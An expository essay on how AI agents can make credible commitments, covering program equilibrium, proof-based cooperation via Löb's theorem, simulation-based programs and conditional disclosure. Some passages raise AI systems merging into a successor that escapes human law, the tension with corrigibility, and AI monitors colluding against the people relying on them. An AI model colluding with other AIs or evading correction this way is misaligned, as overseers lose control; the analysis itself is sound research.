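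The principal can still recall the delegate, just as an owner can rewrite a manager's pay contract. The delegate may also be much harder to audit than its instructions. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a delegate that differs from its principal only in its incentives may be no more transparent than the principal. The post suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the partner watches. But carrying out the deal would presumably require a more capable system, which the partner would then have to trust.

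A developer can use training to change an agent's goals, so that it cares about holding out for 60 and does not want to settle for less. Proposals to give agents surrogate goals, which would direct threats at something harmless, depend on this kind of training. But more training can reverse the change, and a saved copy of the earlier version still has the old goals. The developer therefore also needs a way to lock the trained model and all its copies. Even then, an agent that held out in every test may give way in a situation the tests missed.

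**A jointly built successor.** In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed that two AIs could agree on a program, build a new machine to run it while each monitored the construction, hand over all their resources and shut down. Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes this as merging their utility functions, the numerical scales that represent what each agent wants. In the simplest version, the successor maximises

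w × U(Ana) + (1 − w) × U(Ben)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two agents have settled between them. Neither agent is left to change its mind, and the successor has no separate interests to return to.

The handover is risky because one side might keep its resources. Dai proposed that if only Ana's agent hands over, the successor should act exactly as Ana's agent would have, so she loses nothing by going ahead. Concealment is harder to prevent, since Ben's agent might hand over most of its resources and leave a copy running elsewhere with the rest. Some things, such as legal rights, may not be transferable. The merger also only enforces an agreement, so the two agents still have to bargain over w.

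*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests that several AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals, and so not need human law to keep the peace between them.

### Keeping a plan without being tied

All these routes stop an agent from doing something that it, or someone else, might later prefer. Several philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether a rational agent needs such restraints, or whether it could simply decide on a plan and carry it out.

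The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gave a reason for doubt. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You can keep the money even if you don't drink. The contract forbids you to arrange outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to enforce your plan, or to have a hypnotist implant the intention.

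By tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make you ill for a day. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. A large reward for intending to drink is not a reason to drink, so you cannot form the intention at will, any more than you can believe something because someone pays you to.

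The same difficulty arises in bargaining. *Precommitments*, an essay on cooperation between people and AIs, retells Derek Parfit's story of a driver who finds a stranded hitchhiker in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. A hitchhiker who always does what is best at the time would have no reason to pay once safe in the city. The driver, an expert at reading faces, sees this and leaves, and the hitchhiker dies.

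In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser". A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the best consequences for itself. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who seem likely to do the same, even when it would gain more by cheating, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning others can judge their disposition more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

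Suppose that half the population in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma are constrained maximisers, that two of them recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, and that a straightforward maximiser passes for one of them 20 per cent of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 1.7 per meeting and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If straightforward maximisers pass 40 per cent of the time instead, they do better, averaging 1.8 to the constrained maximisers' 1.6.

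Gauthier's next step was more controversial. He argued, in MacIntosh's summary (*Two Gauthiers?*), that it is rational to acquire the disposition for its benefits, and that once one has it, it is rational to act on it. Critics replied that acting on a disposition can be a mistake even if the disposition was worth acquiring. Franssen (1994) objected instead, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, that Gauthier's case works for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, but not if everyone in the population is choosing strategically. Gauthier later gave up this account of rational cooperation.

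Wei Dai reached a similar position from computer science in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which sets out what became known as updateless decision theory. Dai's agent works out which output its program should give for each possible input, counting the effects in every situation where something runs or predicts that program. Under most other decision theories, an agent first takes in what it has observed and then chooses the best action.

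Dai's first example is the counterfactual mugging problem. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that reasons from its present situation refuses, because paying now would only lose it $100. But with a perfect predictor, a program that pays ends up with $5,050 on average (0 on heads, $10,100 on tails), while one that refuses always ends up with $100. The updateless agent pays, and would do so even if the predictor were right only 51 per cent of the time.

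Such an agent would also drink the toxin and pay the driver without needing a hitman or a contract. A reader of *Precommitments* objected that functional decision theory, a related proposal, gets the hitchhiker home without any precommitment in the usual sense. The essay's author replied that the theory succeeds because it gives an agent more power to precommit. They disagree mainly about whether to call this precommitment. Nothing prevents the agent from refusing to pay, but it will pay if it really follows the theory.

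An updateless agent cannot bind itself to just any policy, because it keeps only the plans that were best given its original beliefs and goals. A partner has to know those beliefs and goals to know which plans the agent will keep.

The partner also has to know that the agent follows the theory. An ordinary agent has an incentive to pretend that it does, and its owner could retrain it after the deal. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes two people who each design an AI to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither AI can see the other's code. Designers who would defect themselves should program their AIs to defect as well, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless program, because the other AI can't see a disposition to cooperate and so won't cooperate in response to it.

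*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that agents unable to read one another might jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power, solely to judge whether each agent intends to keep its promises. The arbitrator would have to keep growing as the agents did, and the agreements it made possible would have to be worth more than the resources it used. Decision theory may remove the need for a mechanism that locks in an agent's policy, but the agent's partner still needs a way to check that policy.

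### Mechanism and context

A partner who relies on a commitment has to trust both a mechanism and its context. The mechanism is whatever binds the agent, such as a lock or a program, and the partner can inspect and test it. The context is everything else that must be true for a working mechanism to ensure that the promise is kept. In the travel contract, the mechanism keeps recorded spending below 2,000 euros, and part of the context is that the payment service charges nothing beyond what is on record. Ciliberto and colleagues also imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent could keep every term and still deliver a useless trip.

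The DAO was an investment fund that ran without managers, as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. When investors withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before reducing their balance. In June 2016 an attacker exploited this flaw with a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the contract updated the balance, and took about $50 million. This was a failure of the mechanism, which a formal proof of the right property could have caught.

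No party to the contract could have reversed the payments. But in July, within weeks of the attack, most of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the ledger itself, which moved the money to a new contract from which investors could recover it. A minority refused and kept using the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. The rescue was good for investors, but it also showed that a smart contract is unbreakable only while the community that maintains its ledger is unwilling to intervene.

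Terra was a blockchain project whose currency, UST, was supposed to stay at one dollar. Its code let anyone exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, Terra's other currency. Redeeming a million UST created 12,500 LUNA when LUNA was at $80, but 100 million when it was at one cent. In May 2022, UST holders lost confidence and rushed to redeem. The new LUNA pushed down LUNA's price, so each further redemption created even more of it. The two currencies lost about $45 billion in value within a week.

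Terra's collapse did not require a flaw in its code. Under the exchange rule, holders of Terra's stablecoin could get a dollar's worth of LUNA for each coin, but they wanted something they could sell for a dollar, and LUNA was that only while other people were willing to buy it. A correct proof that the program followed its specification would not have protected them.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose writing the context down. For each assumption that remains, the parties record the evidence for it, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. Before they sign, an AI assistant could search for outcomes that satisfy the terms but nobody would want, such as the trip with mismatched dates, and show them to the parties. Where a term calls for judgment, the parties agree on a procedure and treat its verdict as true, although a hotel might then write its description to get a high rating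 from the model that evaluates it. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works in practice. The approach would help most with familiar transactions, where people already know what tends to go wrong.

### The cost of having no way back

These mistakes do more harm when the lock is stronger. Suppose Ana can lock in a demand for 60 of 100 units, and would otherwise expect an even split with Ben. An accident might destroy half the goods before the deal is done. Without the lock, they would then split the remaining 50 units and she would get 25. With the lock, her demand would exceed what is left and she would get nothing. The lock is worth having only if the chance of such an accident is below about 29 per cent.

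That leaves a lot of room for error. But if her commitment were a threat to do something terrible, and she would lose 10,000 units if the accident set it off, the chance of the accident would have to be below about one in a thousand. Few people could estimate the probability of an unforeseen event that precisely.

Ana could add an exception for accidents, but someone or something would then have to decide whether an accident had happened, and Ben would gain by faking one. Each exception protects her against a mistake but also gives somebody a way to undo the commitment. *Precommitments* also warns that people who can make arbitrarily strong commitments may fall victim to scams, or even bind themselves into slavery. Ordinary law protects people from some of these agreements by refusing to enforce them.

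Human control of AI raises the same conflict. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Dai observes in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that this seems to prevent such a system from merging with one that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way. People who can correct one system could also make it break its agreement with the other. Dai worries that corrigible systems would then be at a disadvantage against those that can merge freely, which would pressure developers to give up control.

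The conflict is less severe when the commitment binds assets rather than the agent. In the travel contract, the family's and the agency's obligations last at most 30 days, and the Airlock holds the 300-euro fee. The agency can shut its agent down halfway through, but it can't take the fee, which the family still gets back at the deadline. This works because the Airlock needs only a few simple instructions to return the fee. A commitment that requires years of skilled action, such as running a joint business or monitoring a rival, needs a capable agent to carry it out, and whoever can switch that agent off can end the commitment.

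## Policies that depend on the other side's policy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ana's promise to cooperate if Ben cooperated worked because he moved first and she could see what he had done. If they choose at the same time, neither has an action to respond to. But each could lock in a program that makes the choice, and let the two programs read each other before they act. Ana's action can then depend on Ben's policy.

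Such policies can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if Ana commits to match Ben's action and Ben commits to do the opposite of Ana's, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If both commit to match, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't determine which. The paper avoids these problems by making each policy respond to the text of the other policy instead of the action it produces. Each shop's advertisement would then have to specify a price for each advertisement the rival might print.

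### A program that cooperates only with its own copy

The simplest program of this kind compares the other player's program with its own text, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. (A standard programming trick gives a program access to its own text.) According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard both described it in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz returned to it in 2004. Tennenholtz also introduced the general concept of a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the others, and no player could gain by submitting a different one.

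Suppose Ana and Ben both submit the exact-copy program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program defects, and he gets 1 if his program defects or 0 if it cooperates. He therefore loses at least 2 by switching. The same is true of Ana, so the pair is a program equilibrium. It sustains mutual cooperation in a single simultaneous game, which unbound players could not do. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching when the other's program defects regardless of the text it reads.

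Kalai and colleagues give a human example in which a divorcing couple choose their lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If lawyers know one another's types, each spouse does best to hire a flexible one.

The exact-copy program is very fragile. If Ben's copy contains one extra character, perhaps in a comment that the computer ignores, both programs defect and each player gets 1, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. If two teams implemented the same idea in different programming languages, their programs would also defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but people would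 have to write the list beforehand, and each program on it would have to cooperate in return.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Programs of this kind can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The range depends on each player's guaranteed minimum, the most a player can get when the other side does everything it can to keep that player's payoff low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because Ben can always defect and Ana's best response then gives her 1. In Chicken it is −1, which a driver gets by swerving when the other goes straight. When Ana and Ben divide 100 units, it is zero, because either can demand everything.

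Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the payoffs are feasible and give each player at least its guaranteed minimum (restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them by choosing their strategies independently, with or without randomising. The theorem does not cover programs that never finish running. Economists call results of this type folk theorems, after a similar result about games that the same players repeat many times.

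The construction extends the exact-copy program. The players agree on a target outcome and submit the same text, which contains a part for each of them. If the other player's text is identical, the program plays its part in the target. Otherwise, it plays whatever holds the other player to the minimum. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most the minimum, and the target gives everyone at least that much.

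The target need not be fair. Suppose it requires Ana to cooperate 40 per cent of the time and Ben to cooperate always. She averages 4.2 and he averages 1.2. Ben still does better by complying, because if he submits any other program, Ana's defects and he gets at most 1.

The outcome need not be efficient either. Suppose Ana and Ben divide 100 units using programs that demand 10 if the other program is identical and 100 if it is not. Each gets 10, and 80 units are wasted. Without the programs, this would not be an equilibrium, because either player could demand 90 instead. With them, a player who submits a different program gets nothing. Such programs can therefore keep players in a wasteful arrangement that they could otherwise have left.

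Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that require the players to coordinate their randomness. In their example, each player gets 2 if both fight. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give way, neither gets anything. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each gets 5 on average. If they randomise separately with the same odds, each can average at most about 3.1, because sometimes both fight or both give way.

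Either a mediator or the programs themselves can toss the coin. In a simple version, each player picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into the program. If the numbers match, Ana fights, and otherwise Ben does. Neither player can improve the odds by choosing a particular number, since the other's number is equally likely to match it or not. If a player submits any other kind of program, the opponent fights and that player gets at most 2. With lotteries like this, every average of possible outcomes that gives both players at least their minimum can be reached in equilibrium. The theorem holds even when players are free to decline to commit and play the original game instead.

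With so many equilibria, players may expect different ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two people who can meet only if their AI assistants choose the same one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. Each person might expect the other to submit a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists on its own. The best response is a program that always insists. If both people reason like this, then even though each program can read the other perfectly, they don't meet and both get nothing.

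### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A less fragile program would check what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. It could do this by running the other program, but if Ana's program runs Ben's and Ben's runs Ana's, neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe computer programs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

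Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed using a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection seems just as consistent with that rule.

Write □X for the statement "X has a proof". Löb's theorem holds for any formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic:

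If the system proves □X → X, then it proves X.

The formula □X → X means that a proof of X can be trusted. The theorem implies that a system can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway, so the condition is harder to meet than it may look. FairBots are unusual because their design makes the condition true.

Let A be the statement that Ana's FairBot cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ana's. They may have written their programs differently. Barasz and colleagues then argue as follows:

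1. □A → B, because Ben's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ana's will. Likewise, □B → A.
2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

So a proof of mutual cooperation exists. Each program finds that the other will cooperate, and does the same.

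This result can still seem mysterious because it relies on Löb's theorem. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how the theorem's proof applies here. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. The system can also prove that S has one, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together with S, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and once such a proof exists, they do. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is what S states, so we have proved S, and both programs therefore cooperate.

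The same argument doesn't work for defection, because a FairBot doesn't act on a proof that the other will defect. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different axioms.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so its owner gets 3 when defecting would have earned 5. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

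PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second check. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires proving that FairBot's search finds nothing, which in turn requires knowing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for the second check only.

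### Proofs of limited length

These programs search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch and colleagues therefore study programs that look only for proofs of at most k characters. Their version of FairBot is called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

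The limit matters because a program that reaches it without finding a proof still has to act. If CUPOD can only check proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of that defection is longer. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

A bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to such programs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k above some point, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) has such a proof for every large enough k. Two DUPOCs with a large enough limit therefore cooperate. The theorem shows that such a limit exists but doesn't give its value.

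When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, about 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both would defect. They usually reasoned that each program has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. The self-referring sentence in Löb's argument avoids this regress.

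Two CUPODs with a large limit both defect, by the same argument with the actions swapped. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, so such a proof is self-fulfilling. A program that cooperates by default therefore does worse against its own kind than one that requires proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues suggest that companies or other institutions that have cooperated only because neither could predict the other may both defect if they open their inner workings to each other. They recommend that such institutions first adopt the rule of cooperating once they can see that the other side will.

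Finding the proof could take a great deal of computation. The simplest search tries every possible string in alphabetical order, and with 100 symbols there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But this works best when the programs are similar, and Critch and colleagues don't establish how different two practical versions could be.

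DUPOC also cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate. If Ben's program would cooperate but its code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, Ana's DUPOC defects. This gives Ben a reason to write clear code, but he may not be able to if his agent is a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a network.

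### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but they expected DUPOC to defect and CUPOD to cooperate. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program gives the other. If this symmetry were exact, the programs would have to take opposite actions, and DUPOC would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But the two words also appear inside the proof system, and exchanging them there might lengthen or invalidate some proofs.

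In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They specified a proof system in which the two actions are symbols for the numbers 0 and 1, with an axiom that leaves open which is which. Swapping the symbols in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The mirror argument then works, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every value of k.

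With the payoffs of our Prisoner's Dilemma and a large enough k, a choice between the two programs comes to this:

| | Ben submits DUPOC | Ben submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ana submits DUPOC | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Ana submits CUPOD | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the original game, but the tempting choice is now to submit DUPOC. It is better for each player whatever the other submits, and if both submit it they cooperate.

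Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It took around two months and about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. They also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough limit it defects against every program. A proof that it will defect makes "if I cooperate, the other defects" true automatically, because the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists, whatever the other program is. Since specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, negotiators should be wary of relying on their intuition about longer ones.

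Some outcomes remain unknown because showing that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search allows. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters. This problem arises in a version of PrudentBot, examined by Duclaux and colleagues, that uses the same limit for both of its checks. Whether two copies of it cooperate depends on how long a proof must be to show that no shorter proof reaches a contradiction, which is an unsolved question in logic. If the necessary proof exceeds the limit, both copies defect. A much larger limit for the second check might solve this, since a long enough proof can always confirm that a finite search failed.

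Duclaux and colleagues also looked at which equilibrium a population of programs might reach. They simulated a mix of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every run ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of runs did. This is encouraging for the theory, but it depends on which programs the researchers included and on each program seeing exactly what it faces. The researchers also warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same means to collude against the people relying on them.

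### Running the other program instead

Even if nobody can prove anything useful about Ben's agent, Ana's program may still be able to run it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a way to do this without an endless loop of simulations. With a small probability, Ana's program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates Ben's agent playing against it and copies what Ben's agent does in the simulation.

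Suppose both players submit this program and the probability is 5 per cent. Ana's program usually simulates Ben's, which usually simulates Ana's, and so on. But each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain is 19 simulations long on average, and fewer than one chain in a hundred is longer than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the one simulating it cooperates too, and so does each one before it. The two real programs therefore always cooperate, even though each has only a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without simulating the other.

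If Ben submits a program that always defects, Ana's program cooperates 5 per cent of the time and defects otherwise. He averages 1.2, below the 3 he would get by cooperating. A program that defects only sometimes doesn't help him either, because it is as likely to defect in Ana's simulation as in the real game. With these payoffs, cooperating is Ben's best choice as long as Ana's program cooperates without simulating his less than a third of the time.

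Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The chain of simulations takes the place of the earlier rounds. This method ignores how the other program works, so it gives the same response to any two programs that behave alike. Ana needs a copy of Ben's agent that she can run, but neither she nor her program has to analyze how it works.

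With three or more players, this method's simulations can multiply faster than they stop, because each program simulates at least two others, and each of those simulates at least two more. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program randomly choose a number of imaginary earlier rounds and simulate every program, including itself, in those rounds. It passes each simulated program a shortened list of random numbers that places it earlier in the sequence. The simulations therefore always reach a first round, in which programs act without simulating anyone. A program can also look back over several rounds instead of one, which allows more elaborate punishments. It has to store its results to avoid repeating simulations and keep the running time manageable.

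The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on whether they share a source of random numbers. For programs that do, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem almost as broad as that of Kalai and colleagues. Every average of possible outcomes is an equilibrium if it gives each player strictly more than its minimum.

Without shared randomness, some of those outcomes cannot be achieved. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing. The others can prevent this if both hire lawyers, who enforce a split of 9 each, but one lawyer alone is useless against a runaway.

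Suppose one pirate's program runs off at random three-quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it separately, and each simulation has a three-quarters chance of showing it run. Often only one of them responds, and both hire lawyers only nine times in sixteen. The disloyal pirate averages 10.75 pieces, or about 10.66 if the others respond by running off instead. Both figures are higher than the 10 pieces from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the programs shared random numbers, their simulations would all show the same behaviour and they could respond together.

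Cooper and colleagues find that, in general, their programs can sustain an outcome without shared randomness roughly when no player could gain by deviating with any given probability if each of the others independently notices with that same probability. This condition always holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, provided that everyone gets more than the minimum. They also show that no program that relies on simulation can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness. The exact-copy program can, because it reads the other program's text and so catches changes that simulation might miss, but accidental differences are also far more likely to trigger its punishment.

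### Revealing private facts on conditions

All the programs so far are designed for players who know each other's payoffs. But negotiations can also fail, as Fearon argued about war, because one side knows something it cannot safely prove. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to this case.

In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 units and a war reduces each side's payoff by 10. A strong defender would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, so war is worth 60 to a strong defender and 20 to a weak one. The other country proposes the split, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the defender is strong. If it offers 60, either type of defender accepts and it keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak defender accepts but a strong one fights, and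 it averages 68. It therefore offers 20 and risks a war.

A strong defender could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Suppose that in a surprise attack there, the defender would lose 30 and the other country would gain 15, while in an attack on the wrong place the attacker would lose 20. The attack is worth making only after an inspection has shown the attacker where to strike. If the strong defender admitted inspectors, it might be offered 60 and then lose 30. It therefore keeps them out, and the war happens even though the defender could have proved its strength.

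DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs make disclosure depend on the other program. The defender's program reveals its strength and its weak point only to a program that is bound to offer 62 to a strong defender and 22 to a weak one, and not to attack the weak point. If the defender reveals nothing, the proposer's program goes to war. With these programs, the two sides don't fight, either kind of defender gets 2 units more than it would from fighting, and the proposer averages 70 instead of 68.

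This works only if the defender can't fake what it reveals. Françoise Forges proved a folk theorem in 2013 for commitments between players with private information, but her players could not prove what they knew, so an equilibrium also had to give nobody a reason to lie. That would rule out the deal above, because a weak defender would claim to be strong and collect 62. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that verifiable and conditional disclosure removes this restriction. Any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least its minimum, given what that player privately knows. This includes every efficient outcome. The programs therefore remove the waste that occurs when a deal would benefit everyone but the side with the crucial information would lose by revealing it. They don't determine which of the possible deals the players will reach.

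To put this into practice, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's program. Their version discloses unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other programs to check whether they disclose and keep to the agreed plan. The programs share a random signal, so they all disclose unconditionally at the same time and the simulations end. Because of this small probability, a player may gain slightly by submitting a different program. If the probability is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

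In practice, reading an agent's code may also reveal its secrets before any condition has been met. Developers could keep the private information in a separate module and show the other side only the part that makes decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can fully inspect each other and report only what their programs agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Both sides would need good reason to trust the box.

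## How accurate the partner's check has to be

The programs in the previous section read each other's code without error or ran exact copies of each other. A real partner will often have a less reliable check, such as a test that occasionally gives the wrong answer. In some bargaining games, a check that is right 99 times in 100 preserves about 99 per cent of a commitment's value, but in others even a tiny error can destroy all of it.

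### A first move seen through noise

The economist Kyle Bagwell gave the best-known example. Ana, the leader, plays S or C, and then Ben, the follower, does the same. Their payoffs are (Ana's first):

| | Ben plays S | Ben plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Ana plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Ana plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Ana and Ben choose at the same time, Ana plays C, which gives her 1 more than S whatever Ben does. Ben's best response is C, so each gets 4. If Ben sees Ana's choice first, his best response is to match it. Ana then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so she commits to S and gains 1 by moving first.

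Now suppose Ben sees only a signal of Ana's choice, and the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which Ana always plays S. Ben would know that she does, so he would treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But if he plays S whatever the signal shows, Ana can switch to C and get 6. The same reasoning applies even if the signal is wrong once in a billion times. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning those without randomising, is the one where both play C. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

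Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players randomise. With a 99 per cent accurate signal, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which Ana plays S 99 per cent of the time. Ben always plays S when the signal is S, and does so about 49 per cent of the time when it is C.

Ben can see a signal of C either because Ana played S and the signal was wrong (probability 0.99 × 0.01) or because she played C and it was right (0.01 × 0.99). These are equally likely, so Ben expects 2.5 from either action and is willing to randomise. The probabilities he uses make Ana indifferent between S and C, and she earns about 4.99. She loses only about 0.01 of the 1 unit that commitment was worth.

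Ana's payoff falls slowly as the signal gets less accurate, to about 4.88 at 90 per cent accuracy and 4.5 at 75 per cent. Below that, it drops back to 4. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria at each level of accuracy and found that the equilibrium with these higher payoffs exists only if the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time (or wrong at least three-quarters of the time, which is just as informative). At 99 per cent accuracy there is also a third equilibrium, in which Ana plays S only 1 per cent of the time and earns about 4.01, so the theory allows her to keep either nearly all of her advantage or nearly none of it.

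In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with more than two players. They found that when players observe commitments with a little noise, the game almost always still has an outcome close to at least one of the noiseless game's subgame-perfect outcomes, though this can fail for exceptional payoffs.

### Doubt makes a signal useful

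Oddly, Ana has to play C occasionally to keep her advantage, because Ben has no use for a signal about something he already knows. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that this problem rarely arises in practice, because people are never completely sure of someone else's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

In Bagwell's game, a little doubt about what Ana will play is enough to make Ben heed the signal. Suppose he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she would play C regardless. If a 99 per cent accurate signal then shows C, it is probably right, so he acts on it. An ordinary Ana can now play S every time and earn 4.98 on average. The signal's error rate only has to be lower than Ben's prior doubt. This is a problem for a very reliable machine, because the more certain its partner already is of what it will do, the more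 accurate the check must be for the partner to heed it.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also study a check that sometimes fails to give an answer but never gives a wrong one. In their example, the leader gets 7 with a fully visible commitment and 6 without one. The follower sees the leader's choice with some probability. He knows whether he has seen it, but the leader doesn't know. If that probability is at least three-quarters, the leader gets 7 in a pure equilibrium. If it is two-thirds or less, she gets 6.

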